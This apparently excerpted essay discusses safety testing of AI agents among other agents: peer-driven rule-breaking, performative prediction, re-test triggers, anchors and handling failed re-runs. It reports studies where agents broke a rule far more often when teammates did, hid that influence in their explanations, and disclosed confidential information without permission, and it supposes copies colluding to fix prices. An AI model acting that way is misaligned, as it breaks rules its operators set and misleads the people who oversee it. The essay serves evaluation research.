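| One agreed with the rule, then broke it | 48% |
| *Main series* | |
| None changed position | 44% |
| Four changed position | 74% |
| Eight changed position | 98% |

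The agent followed the rule more often when teammates argued for breaking it, and less often when teammates only reported that they had reconsidered. A developer that tested only with agents that argue for misconduct would therefore have concluded that teammates made the model safer. Reading the agent's explanations would not have revealed the teammates' influence either, because the agent never named a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations.

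The teammates were scripts, so they could not respond to the tested agent. A rough calculation of what might happen if they could assumes a large team of identical agents, each reacting to the share of rule-breakers around it as the tested agent did. In the first round, 44% break the rule. Interpolating between the measured values gives 76% in the second round and 96% in the third. This is only an illustration, though Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

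The starting point is artificial, because Check Point adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time. On a task where only 2% of agents cheat at first and a few cheats have little effect on the rest, the same team might stay near 2%. The developer therefore has to measure how the candidate responds to both small and large numbers of rule-breakers. If each violation leads to more than one other on average, rule-breaking can become widespread in the group.

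Check Point also sells a product meant to prevent such violations, so it has an interest in alarming results, and no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. According to @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese news report, the company made the announcement on 12 October 2026 and used only one model in one controlled scenario. Other models may resist better. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that in a test by AE Studio, agents leaked a secret more often among 24 other agents than on an ordinary forum, but one model refused every request in 50 trials.

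Adding more bad influences does not always increase the harm agents do. The Korean newspaper article *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026) reports that a team from New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere tested six models in simulated offices. The researchers varied whether other agents urged the model to skip a safety step, whether its memory contained past violations, and whether a superior told it to act first and get approval later. Without any of these influences, agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases. With two, they did so in 60.1%, and with all three in 50.3%. A developer that measured each influence separately and added up the effects would have expected the highest rate with all three.

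### The candidate as majority and minority

Biologists have long studied whether a few mutants can do better and spread in a population where almost every member behaves the same way. The common strategy is robust to mutation if they can't. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They want an agent's cooperation to resist uncooperative newcomers, to stay stable where possible, and to change only when a better form of cooperation is available.

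A contest with 25 teams tested for this, with the evaluated agent in the majority in some games and in the minority in others, as in Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. The five simulated settings included merchants haggling and workers deciding whether to strike. Every team had to build its agent on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so differences in score came from the teams' designs.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more cooperation. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent meant to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuading others, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final, held-out ones, which suggests that they had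 tuned their agents to familiar partners.

A developer should test its candidate in both modes, but passing both still leaves the mixes in between untested, and a group's behavior may shift abruptly at one of them. Cooperation can also be unsafe, as when sellers work together to fix prices. The background agents in Concordia did not learn from one game to the next, so the contest shows how an agent copes with unfamiliar agents, but not how those agents would change after gaining experience with it.

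### Safe before release, unsafe after it

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this with a function D that gives the population resulting from each possible model. They judge a model θ by its performative risk, its average loss in the population that its own release creates:

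PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The symbol ℓ is the loss in a single case, which for a gate can be 1 if the candidate does harm and 0 if it doesn't. A pre-release test measures the harm rate in the existing population, which is 3.1% in the invented example. The performative risk is the harm rate in the population that follows the release, which is 7.2% if the estimate of the later mix is right. The candidate is then unsafe for the later population, even though it is safe for the existing one.

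Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model would in the population it creates. A developer that retrains on that population gets the same model back. A stable model may not exist. Suppose a developer can choose between a trusting model and a suspicious one, and harm includes both losses to the user and unfair treatment of honest people.

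| Harm rate (invented figures) | Few fraudsters | Many fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting model | 1% | 15% |
| Suspicious model | 4% | 5% |

A developer choosing between a trusting model and a suspicious one can end up switching between them endlessly. While there are few fraudsters, the trusting model looks better, so the developer releases it. Fraudsters then arrive, and the developer switches to the suspicious model. The fraudsters leave, and the trusting model looks better again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same cycle.

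A developer who tests only in the current population will miss this with either an absolute or a relative threshold. With few fraudsters, the trusting model scores 1%, which is under a 6% limit and better than its predecessor, the suspicious model. But when each model is tested in the population it creates, the suspicious model does much better, at 4% against 15%. Stability would not guarantee safety either, because a stable model is only the best one available for its own population and might still exceed the limit.

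Repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues measure how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model (ε), how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one (γ), and how much the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data (β). If the loss is well behaved and ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For example, if εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its original value. Retraining may never reach a stable model if εβ/γ is one or more.

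We shouldn't expect these conditions to hold for a large language model among other agents. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point and a population that reacts mildly, whereas a population that tips reacts sharply. Newer work needs weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a result that holds however the population reacts, by allowing a mixture of models instead of a single one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to reach a stable mixture with exponentially fewer deployments. But each deployment in this theory is a release to real people, and a gate decision has to come before the first release.

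The theory also assumes that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same population. It therefore accounts for the candidate's own copies and others' responses, but not for new models that rivals release in the meantime.

### Can a developer simulate adaptation?

One objection is that developers cannot know D in advance. Perdomo and colleagues expect it to be unknown, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) says it is unknown in most cases. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants, they used real credit data but had to assume how applicants would change their behaviour in response to the bank. If developers also have to assume the response, their simulations may only reproduce those assumptions.

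Experiments in which language-model agents adapt to one another answer part of this objection, because the researchers don't write the response. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, according to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). A developer that tested only the first generation would not have learned whether cooperation among its agents would rise or fall.

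A trend toward generosity doesn't have to come from selecting successful strategies, because newcomers might write more generous strategies every time, whether or not generosity helps them succeed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a control group without selection, and a developer should do the same. Vallinder and Hughes also used only one model per population, and they consider mixed populations far more likely in reality.

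Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could choose which of the three models their assistant ran on and whether it was selfish or public-spirited. After each round of games, users compared their results with a random peer's and tended to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish and badly off. The researchers call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it shows where imitation leads but not how long it takes.

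A simpler method starts from a table of what each type of agent earns against each other type. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses it to study whether deceptive agents would displace cooperative ones. If xᵢ is the share of type i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average earnings of type i − average earnings of the whole population)

Types of agent that earn more than the average become more common, and the others decline. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dishonest counterpart earns 6 from the candidate, which believes it, and 1 from any other agent, while an honest counterpart earns 3 from every agent. If all agents meet at random, dishonest counterparts earn more than honest ones once the candidate makes up more than 40% of the market, because 6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. If the candidate's share is 10% at launch, a dishonest counterpart earns only 1.5 on average, so fraudsters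 have no reason to specialise in the candidate. If that share grows to 50%, the average rises to 3.5, which gives them a reason to do so.

The candidate's commercial success can therefore cause the adaptation that makes it unsafe. If exploiters made up 10% of encounters in the later mix, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the score would rise from 7.2% to 9.5%. The developer can't know whether exploiters would reach 10%, but it can measure before release how much a trained exploiter earns and use that to estimate when exploitation would become profitable.

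In real markets the candidate's operators also adapt, by changing its instructions or replacing it, so the candidate and its counterparts keep changing in response to each other. This is called *co-adaptation*. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) describes language-model agents that rewrite their strategies for a bidding game while their opponents do the same. A new strategy may do well against the latest opponents only because it exploits a temporary mix of them, and then do badly against strategies from earlier rounds. A developer that simulates co-adaptation should therefore also test the final candidate against counterparts from earlier rounds.

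Simulations can't reliably predict the size or timing of the changes. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents learn from outcomes and vote on shared norms. The norms depend on the model, its settings and the wording of its instructions. A developer should vary all of these and trust only the conclusions that hold throughout. If harm grows under every plausible learning rule, the developer has a good reason to hold the candidate back. If it grows under only some, the developer at least knows to find out which rules match how agents adapt after release.

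People are harder to simulate, because most human proxies don't learn. The developer can have the same recruited participants return for several sessions and check whether the harm rate changes as they get to know the candidate. This would reveal changes such as growing trust, although participants won't discover in a few weeks everything that millions of users will.

A small first release would provide real data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the trade-off between never deploying, which avoids changing the population but can't lead to a stable model, and deploying too eagerly, which may change the population overwhelmingly. But even a cautious start would provide little evidence about tipping. While copies of the candidate make up only 5% of counterparts, groups consisting entirely of copies will hardly ever form. In the invented market, fraudsters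 also have no reason to target the candidate until its share reaches 40%, so months without trouble at 5% would be weak evidence that the candidate is safe at 50%.

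## When to re-run the test and how to replace counterparts

A pass at launch becomes weaker evidence as the population changes, so the developer has to retest the *deployed model* (the former candidate, now in use). It should decide before release what will trigger a retest. The developer also has to update the reference population, which makes the new score hard to compare with the old one.

### Five triggers

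| Trigger | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Tests when nothing has changed, and rushed work before deadlines | Changes between dates |
| A major new model from any developer | Frequent tests, and access to each new model | Minor updates and fine-tuned versions |
| A measured change in the mix | Constant counting of encounters | Counterparts that change their behaviour but not their share |
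| An incident | Somebody has already suffered harm | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| An update to the deployed model | A test for every update | Everything that changes outside the company |

A fixed date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, but it can lead to hasty work. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that the extra days improved the tests. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

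Shorter intervals don't always find a problem sooner. In the invented example, if the model's own copies spread at the rate assumed earlier, the deployed model crosses the 6% limit soon after the fifth month. A developer that tests every three months would pass the model at month three and discover the failure at month six, the same day as a developer that tests every six months.

A trigger based on the mix would work better here. A cautious developer could promise a pass only while copies of its own model make up no more than 27% of the mix, so it could set the trigger there. The mix would reach that share after about three and a half months, leaving roughly seven weeks for a new test before the model crosses the limit. The developer can also recalculate the score every week from the harm rates it already has, but this won't detect any change in those rates.

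For new models from other companies, the developer has to define "major" in advance, or it could dismiss any inconvenient model as minor. Share of encounters is a better criterion than capability, since a cheap and mediocre model can become very common. The score formula can be used to set a cut-off. Suppose a newcomer takes its encounters from older models, with which the deployed model has a harm rate of 2%. In the worst case, the deployed model does harm in every encounter with the newcomer, and each percentage point of share adds 0.98 points to the score. With today's mix the score is 2.9 points below the limit, so an untested newcomer can't push the score over the limit until its share reaches about 3%. The developer has until then to obtain the newcomer and test it. A worst-case threshold would allow no grace period, because it doesn't depend on share.

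If each encounter involves only two agents, the developer can add a new type of counterpart without re-running the whole test. It can keep its existing results for the other types and run about 700 encounters with the new one, which is enough to measure a harm rate of 8% to within two percentage points. If encounters involve larger groups, it would also have to run new combinations of agents.

Incidents can reveal kinds of counterpart that nobody thought to include. For example, OpenAI added its message-board test after the Hugging Face attack. But a model with a harm rate of 3.1% does harm every day, so the developer needs to define an incident more narrowly than any harm, such as a type of harm or counterpart that the test didn't cover. Some harm will still go undetected, such as price-fixing between copies of the model that work for competing shops.

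The developer should re-run the test when it updates its own model, since it always knows when this happens. This trigger should cover retraining and changes to instructions, tools, memory and reasoning settings. An update changes both sides of every encounter between copies of the model, so the new test should start with those copies as counterparts.

It is safer to combine these triggers than to rely on any one of them. Testers can recalculate the score from the mix every week, run partial tests in response to newcomers, incidents and updates, and keep a fixed date for a full test in case the other triggers miss something.

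### What frameworks and rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets both a schedule and triggers for analysing the risks of the company's own models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report covers every model the company offers publicly on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

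Under the policy, Anthropic must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends its own models partly by arguing that they add little to that risk. A competitor's release could therefore change the argument in the next report, but would not make that report due any sooner.

OpenAI does not seem to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework yet. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing framework, which largely dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version, which METR quotes, applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how an existing model is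 deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The practices that OpenAI has described since August, such as a safety review before each new stage of deployment, also depend on what happens to its own model.

Google DeepMind's rules have a gap for models that stay in use for a long time. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release and reassesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It does this "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model", but customers may keep using the older model after a more capable one is deployed. In the invented example, older models account for 40% of today's encounters. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)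 replaced version 3.0 in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This matters for re-testing because someone has to judge whether a change is "material".

The EU Code of Practice has the widest set of triggers. Companies that sign it run lighter evaluations at points they define, based for instance on time, training compute or user access. They also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". For their most capable models on the market, they must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months.

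Other companies use similar intervals. According to METR's survey, Microsoft checks every six months, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, checks every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

None of these triggers explicitly covers other developers' agents. The Code's clause on undermined justifications comes closest, because it isn't limited to changes in the model itself. If a company had justified a release with a multi-agent test, and interactions with a popular new rival agent then led to much more harm, the justification would arguably no longer hold. But the company would have to notice this and interpret the clause that way. OpenAI's clause, reported by Fortune, lets the company change its requirements when a rival releases a model without comparable safeguards, but it doesn't call for a new test.

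These documents also deal mainly with severe or catastrophic risks, so a price cartel among vending machines would not normally trigger a reassessment under any of them. A developer that requires a multi-agent test before release could use their reassessment intervals, but would have to write its own triggers for changes in the population of agents.

### Linking two editions

An *edition* is one fixed version of the reference population and its mix. Suppose that, in the invented example, a new rival has become popular since the release. In the second edition, the developer halves the older models' share from 40% to 20% and gives the other 20% to the new rival. The deployed model does harm in 8% of its encounters with this rival, so its score is now 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 4.3%, up from 3.1%, although the model hasn't changed.

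The deployed model's published score is 3.1%, but it scores 4.3% in the second edition. Lower scores are better, so a successor that scores 4.0% in the second edition is an improvement. A developer using a relative threshold based on the old score would block it. The developer can only know that the successor is better if it runs the deployed model on both editions.

The deployed model scored 1.2 points higher with the new edition than with the old one, but a successor's score may not shift by the same amount. A successor that scores 4.0% with the new edition might therefore not score 2.8% with the old one. The next table shows three possible successors to test this conversion.

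| Model (invented figures) | Own copies | Rivals' earlier models | Older models | People | New rival | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 12% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 8% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Successor A | 12% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Successor B | 9% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 8% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Successor C | 12% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

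The conversion is correct only for successor B, which performs exactly as badly with the new rival as the deployed model. Successor C improved greatly with the new rival but got worse with two other types, and would have scored 4.5% in the first edition. The developer should therefore compare models within one edition and publish the harm rate for each counterpart type, so that readers can see where an improvement came from.

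The absolute limit should stay the same even if the population becomes harder and the deployed model's score rises to 6.5%. Even if the model is no worse than before, it now does harm more often, which is what the limit concerns. The link between editions helps the developer compare models fairly, but it doesn't justify accepting more harm.

### Anchors and rotation

Anchors make the link more precise. If the developer tested the deployed model 1,000 times in each edition with entirely new samples, the measured shift of 1.2 points would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. But 80% of the encounters involve the same counterparts in the same shares. Only the part that moved affects the result:

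shift = 0.20 × (8 − 2) = 1.2 points

With 250 encounters each for the older models and the new rival, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, with a quarter of the work.

This shortcut assumes that the harm rates with the anchors have stayed the same, which the developer should check. If the deployed model did harm in 2% of 1,000 encounters with an anchor and now does so in 4%, the increase is probably not due to chance. Somebody may have changed a tool, the instructions for judging harm, or the anchor. The developer has to find the cause before it can attribute any difference to the new counterparts.

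An anchor, meaning a counterpart that stays the same from one test to the next, doesn't have to count toward the score. Once hardly anyone uses a model, the developer can reduce its weight to zero and still run it to check that the test works as before. This removes most of the conflict between updating the counterparts to match the market and keeping results comparable. Old models, scripts and saved exploiters can serve as anchors, but copies of the candidate can't, because they change with every candidate, and neither can people, because they learn.

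The rest of the population can rotate, with a few counterparts leaving and a few joining in each edition. However, small errors in linking each edition to the next add up. If each link has an independent error of 0.4 points, nine links have an error of 0.4 × √9 = 1.2 points, as large as the shift in the example. The developer should occasionally run one model on both the first and latest editions, which requires the first edition's counterparts to still be available.

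Close comparisons remain uncertain even with a good link. The successor leads the deployed model by 0.3 points, but with 1,000 runs per model, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 points, half the lead, would take roughly 35,000 runs per model.

### Retired models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers, shows what can go wrong when the set of counterparts changes without clear rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had been "silently deprecated", whereas the Arena's code listed only 47 as deprecated.

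Retiring a model matters because ratings often rely on shared opponents to compare models that have never faced each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A ranks above C. Once B is retired, new models can't face it, so comparisons between old and new models depend on fewer shared opponents. A retired model's rating also reflects the questions users asked while it was active. If users have since moved from trivia to programming, the rating may poorly predict how the model would do now.

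A release gate measures harm directly, so a missing opponent doesn't distort its scores in quite this way. But the developer in the invented example would have the same difficulty if it retired the deployed model before testing the successor. It would have scores of 3.1% from one population and 4.0% from another, and couldn't tell which model was safer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the Arena selected models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta for comparisons much more often than models from other providers. More comparisons make a model's rating more precise and can tell its provider more about what users ask. In December 2024, after the researchers' first inquiries, the Arena published a policy committing it to a consistent sampling rate, but the researchers continued to see differences in sampling rates. A developer with a release gate should therefore publish how many encounters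 it actually ran with each counterpart, as well as how many it planned.

The Arena also let providers keep some submitted models private, so a provider could test several versions and reveal only a good one. It didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. In a gate, the developer should report every version it submitted to the test, and it must release only the version that passed.

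### When an anchor disappears

An anchor that runs on another company's computers is available only as long as that company offers it. If the provider announces a withdrawal, the developer can test the deployed model with both the old anchor and its replacement while both are available. If the provider withdraws the anchor without warning, the developer can't do this. Stored transcripts are a poor substitute because they can't respond to a new candidate. The developer should have several anchors from different providers, so that if one is withdrawn, the others can still be used to compare new results with earlier ones.

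With open-weight anchors, the developer doesn't depend on a provider, but open weights alone don't keep a model in a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 64% of the models the Arena silently deprecated were open-weight or fully open-source. Someone still has to decide that the old model is worth the trouble and pay to run it. The developer also has to preserve the software, instructions and tools around it.

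A developer can't learn from open-weight anchors how a withdrawn closed model would have treated the successor. A provider that withdraws an important closed model from sale could leave a copy with an independent tester, who could run it in later editions of the test without giving anyone else access. Providers might refuse for commercial reasons, although an outdated model reveals less about their plans than an unreleased one.

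### Publishing the population or holding part of it back

If the developer publishes the whole reference population, outsiders can repeat the test, point out missing counterparts and check that the weights are reasonable. But the people who train the candidate can also tune it to those counterparts, as the rock-paper-scissors experiment showed. Keeping everything secret prevents this tuning, but it also prevents anyone from noticing if the developer chose easy counterparts.

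The best compromise is probably to publish the anchors, the families of counterparts, their shares and the rules for selecting them, but keep some members of each family secret. Everyone would know, for example, that 20% of encounters involve older models, but not every model and instruction in that group. Exploiters should mostly stay secret as well, because real attackers can copy published ones.

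Because the held-back list is secret, the developer could swap a difficult counterpart for an easier one after seeing the results. The developer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before the test. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. When the developer later reveals the list, anyone can check that it is the original.

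Rotation helps here too. The developer can keep a counterpart secret for one edition, test both the deployed model and its successor with it, and then move it to the published part. The training team should receive only the overall result from the held-back part, since detailed transcripts would let it train against those counterparts. An independent tester could enforce this limit more credibly than another department of the same company.

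The developer should report results for published and held-back counterparts separately. If a candidate does harm in 3% of 1,000 encounters with published counterparts and 5% of 1,000 with held-back ones from the same families, the difference is more than twice its standard error and probably not due to chance.

### What a failed re-run should trigger

If a candidate fails before release, the developer loses time. If a deployed model fails a re-run, people are already exposed to it. With a million encounters a month, the later mix would produce 72,000 cases of harm, 12,000 more than the limit allows. But customers may depend on the model, and withdrawing it overnight could hurt them as well. The developer has less drastic options:

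| Response (invented figures) | Score with the later mix | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.2% | Exceeds the limit |
| Cap own copies at 30% of encounters | 5.3% | Needs a reliable way to recognise copies |
| Block encounters between copies | 2.4% | Stops useful teamwork |
| Return to the predecessor | 4.5% | More harm with rivals' and older models |

The calculation for the cap and the block assumes that the other types keep their proportions to one another. Each response needs preparation. The developer can return to the predecessor only if it has kept that model working and tested it in the current edition, and it can cap encounters between copies only if it has built a way to detect them.

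The developer should decide before the release how it will respond to a failed test, because afterwards it will have revenue to protect and strong reasons to dispute the failure. It could seek a better result by returning to an older mix of counterparts, calling the new rival unrepresentative or trying again. A model with a true harm rate of 7.2% has about an 8% chance of scoring 6% or less in 1,000 runs. With five attempts, the chance of at least one such pass is about one in three. The developer can allow one repeat to rule out a technical fault, but should then count all the runs together.

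The developer also has to decide what happens while the result is in doubt. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an internal monitoring alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A failed re-run rarely calls for a decision that quickly, but the same default would work over a longer period. For instance, a cap on encounters between copies could take effect after two weeks unless the developer has shown that the result was wrong.

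The restriction should last until the model passes, not until a set date. OpenAI took this approach to its paused research in August. Business Today reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. Being strict is easier with internal research, though, because no customers lose a service.

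One serious objection to a fixed response is that if customers leave a restricted model for a rival that does more harm, total harm will rise. Anthropic used a similar argument when it gave up its earlier promise to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

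A developer can check this argument in its own case by running the same test with the rival's model in place of the deployed model. If the rival's model scores below 7.2% with the later mix, the argument fails. If it scores higher, the developer may have grounds for an exception, but a narrow restriction would still be better than none, since few customers would leave over a cap on encounters between copies.

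The plan should set out from the beginning when an exception is allowed and who can approve it. Anthropic's policy has a useful precedent. When a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.
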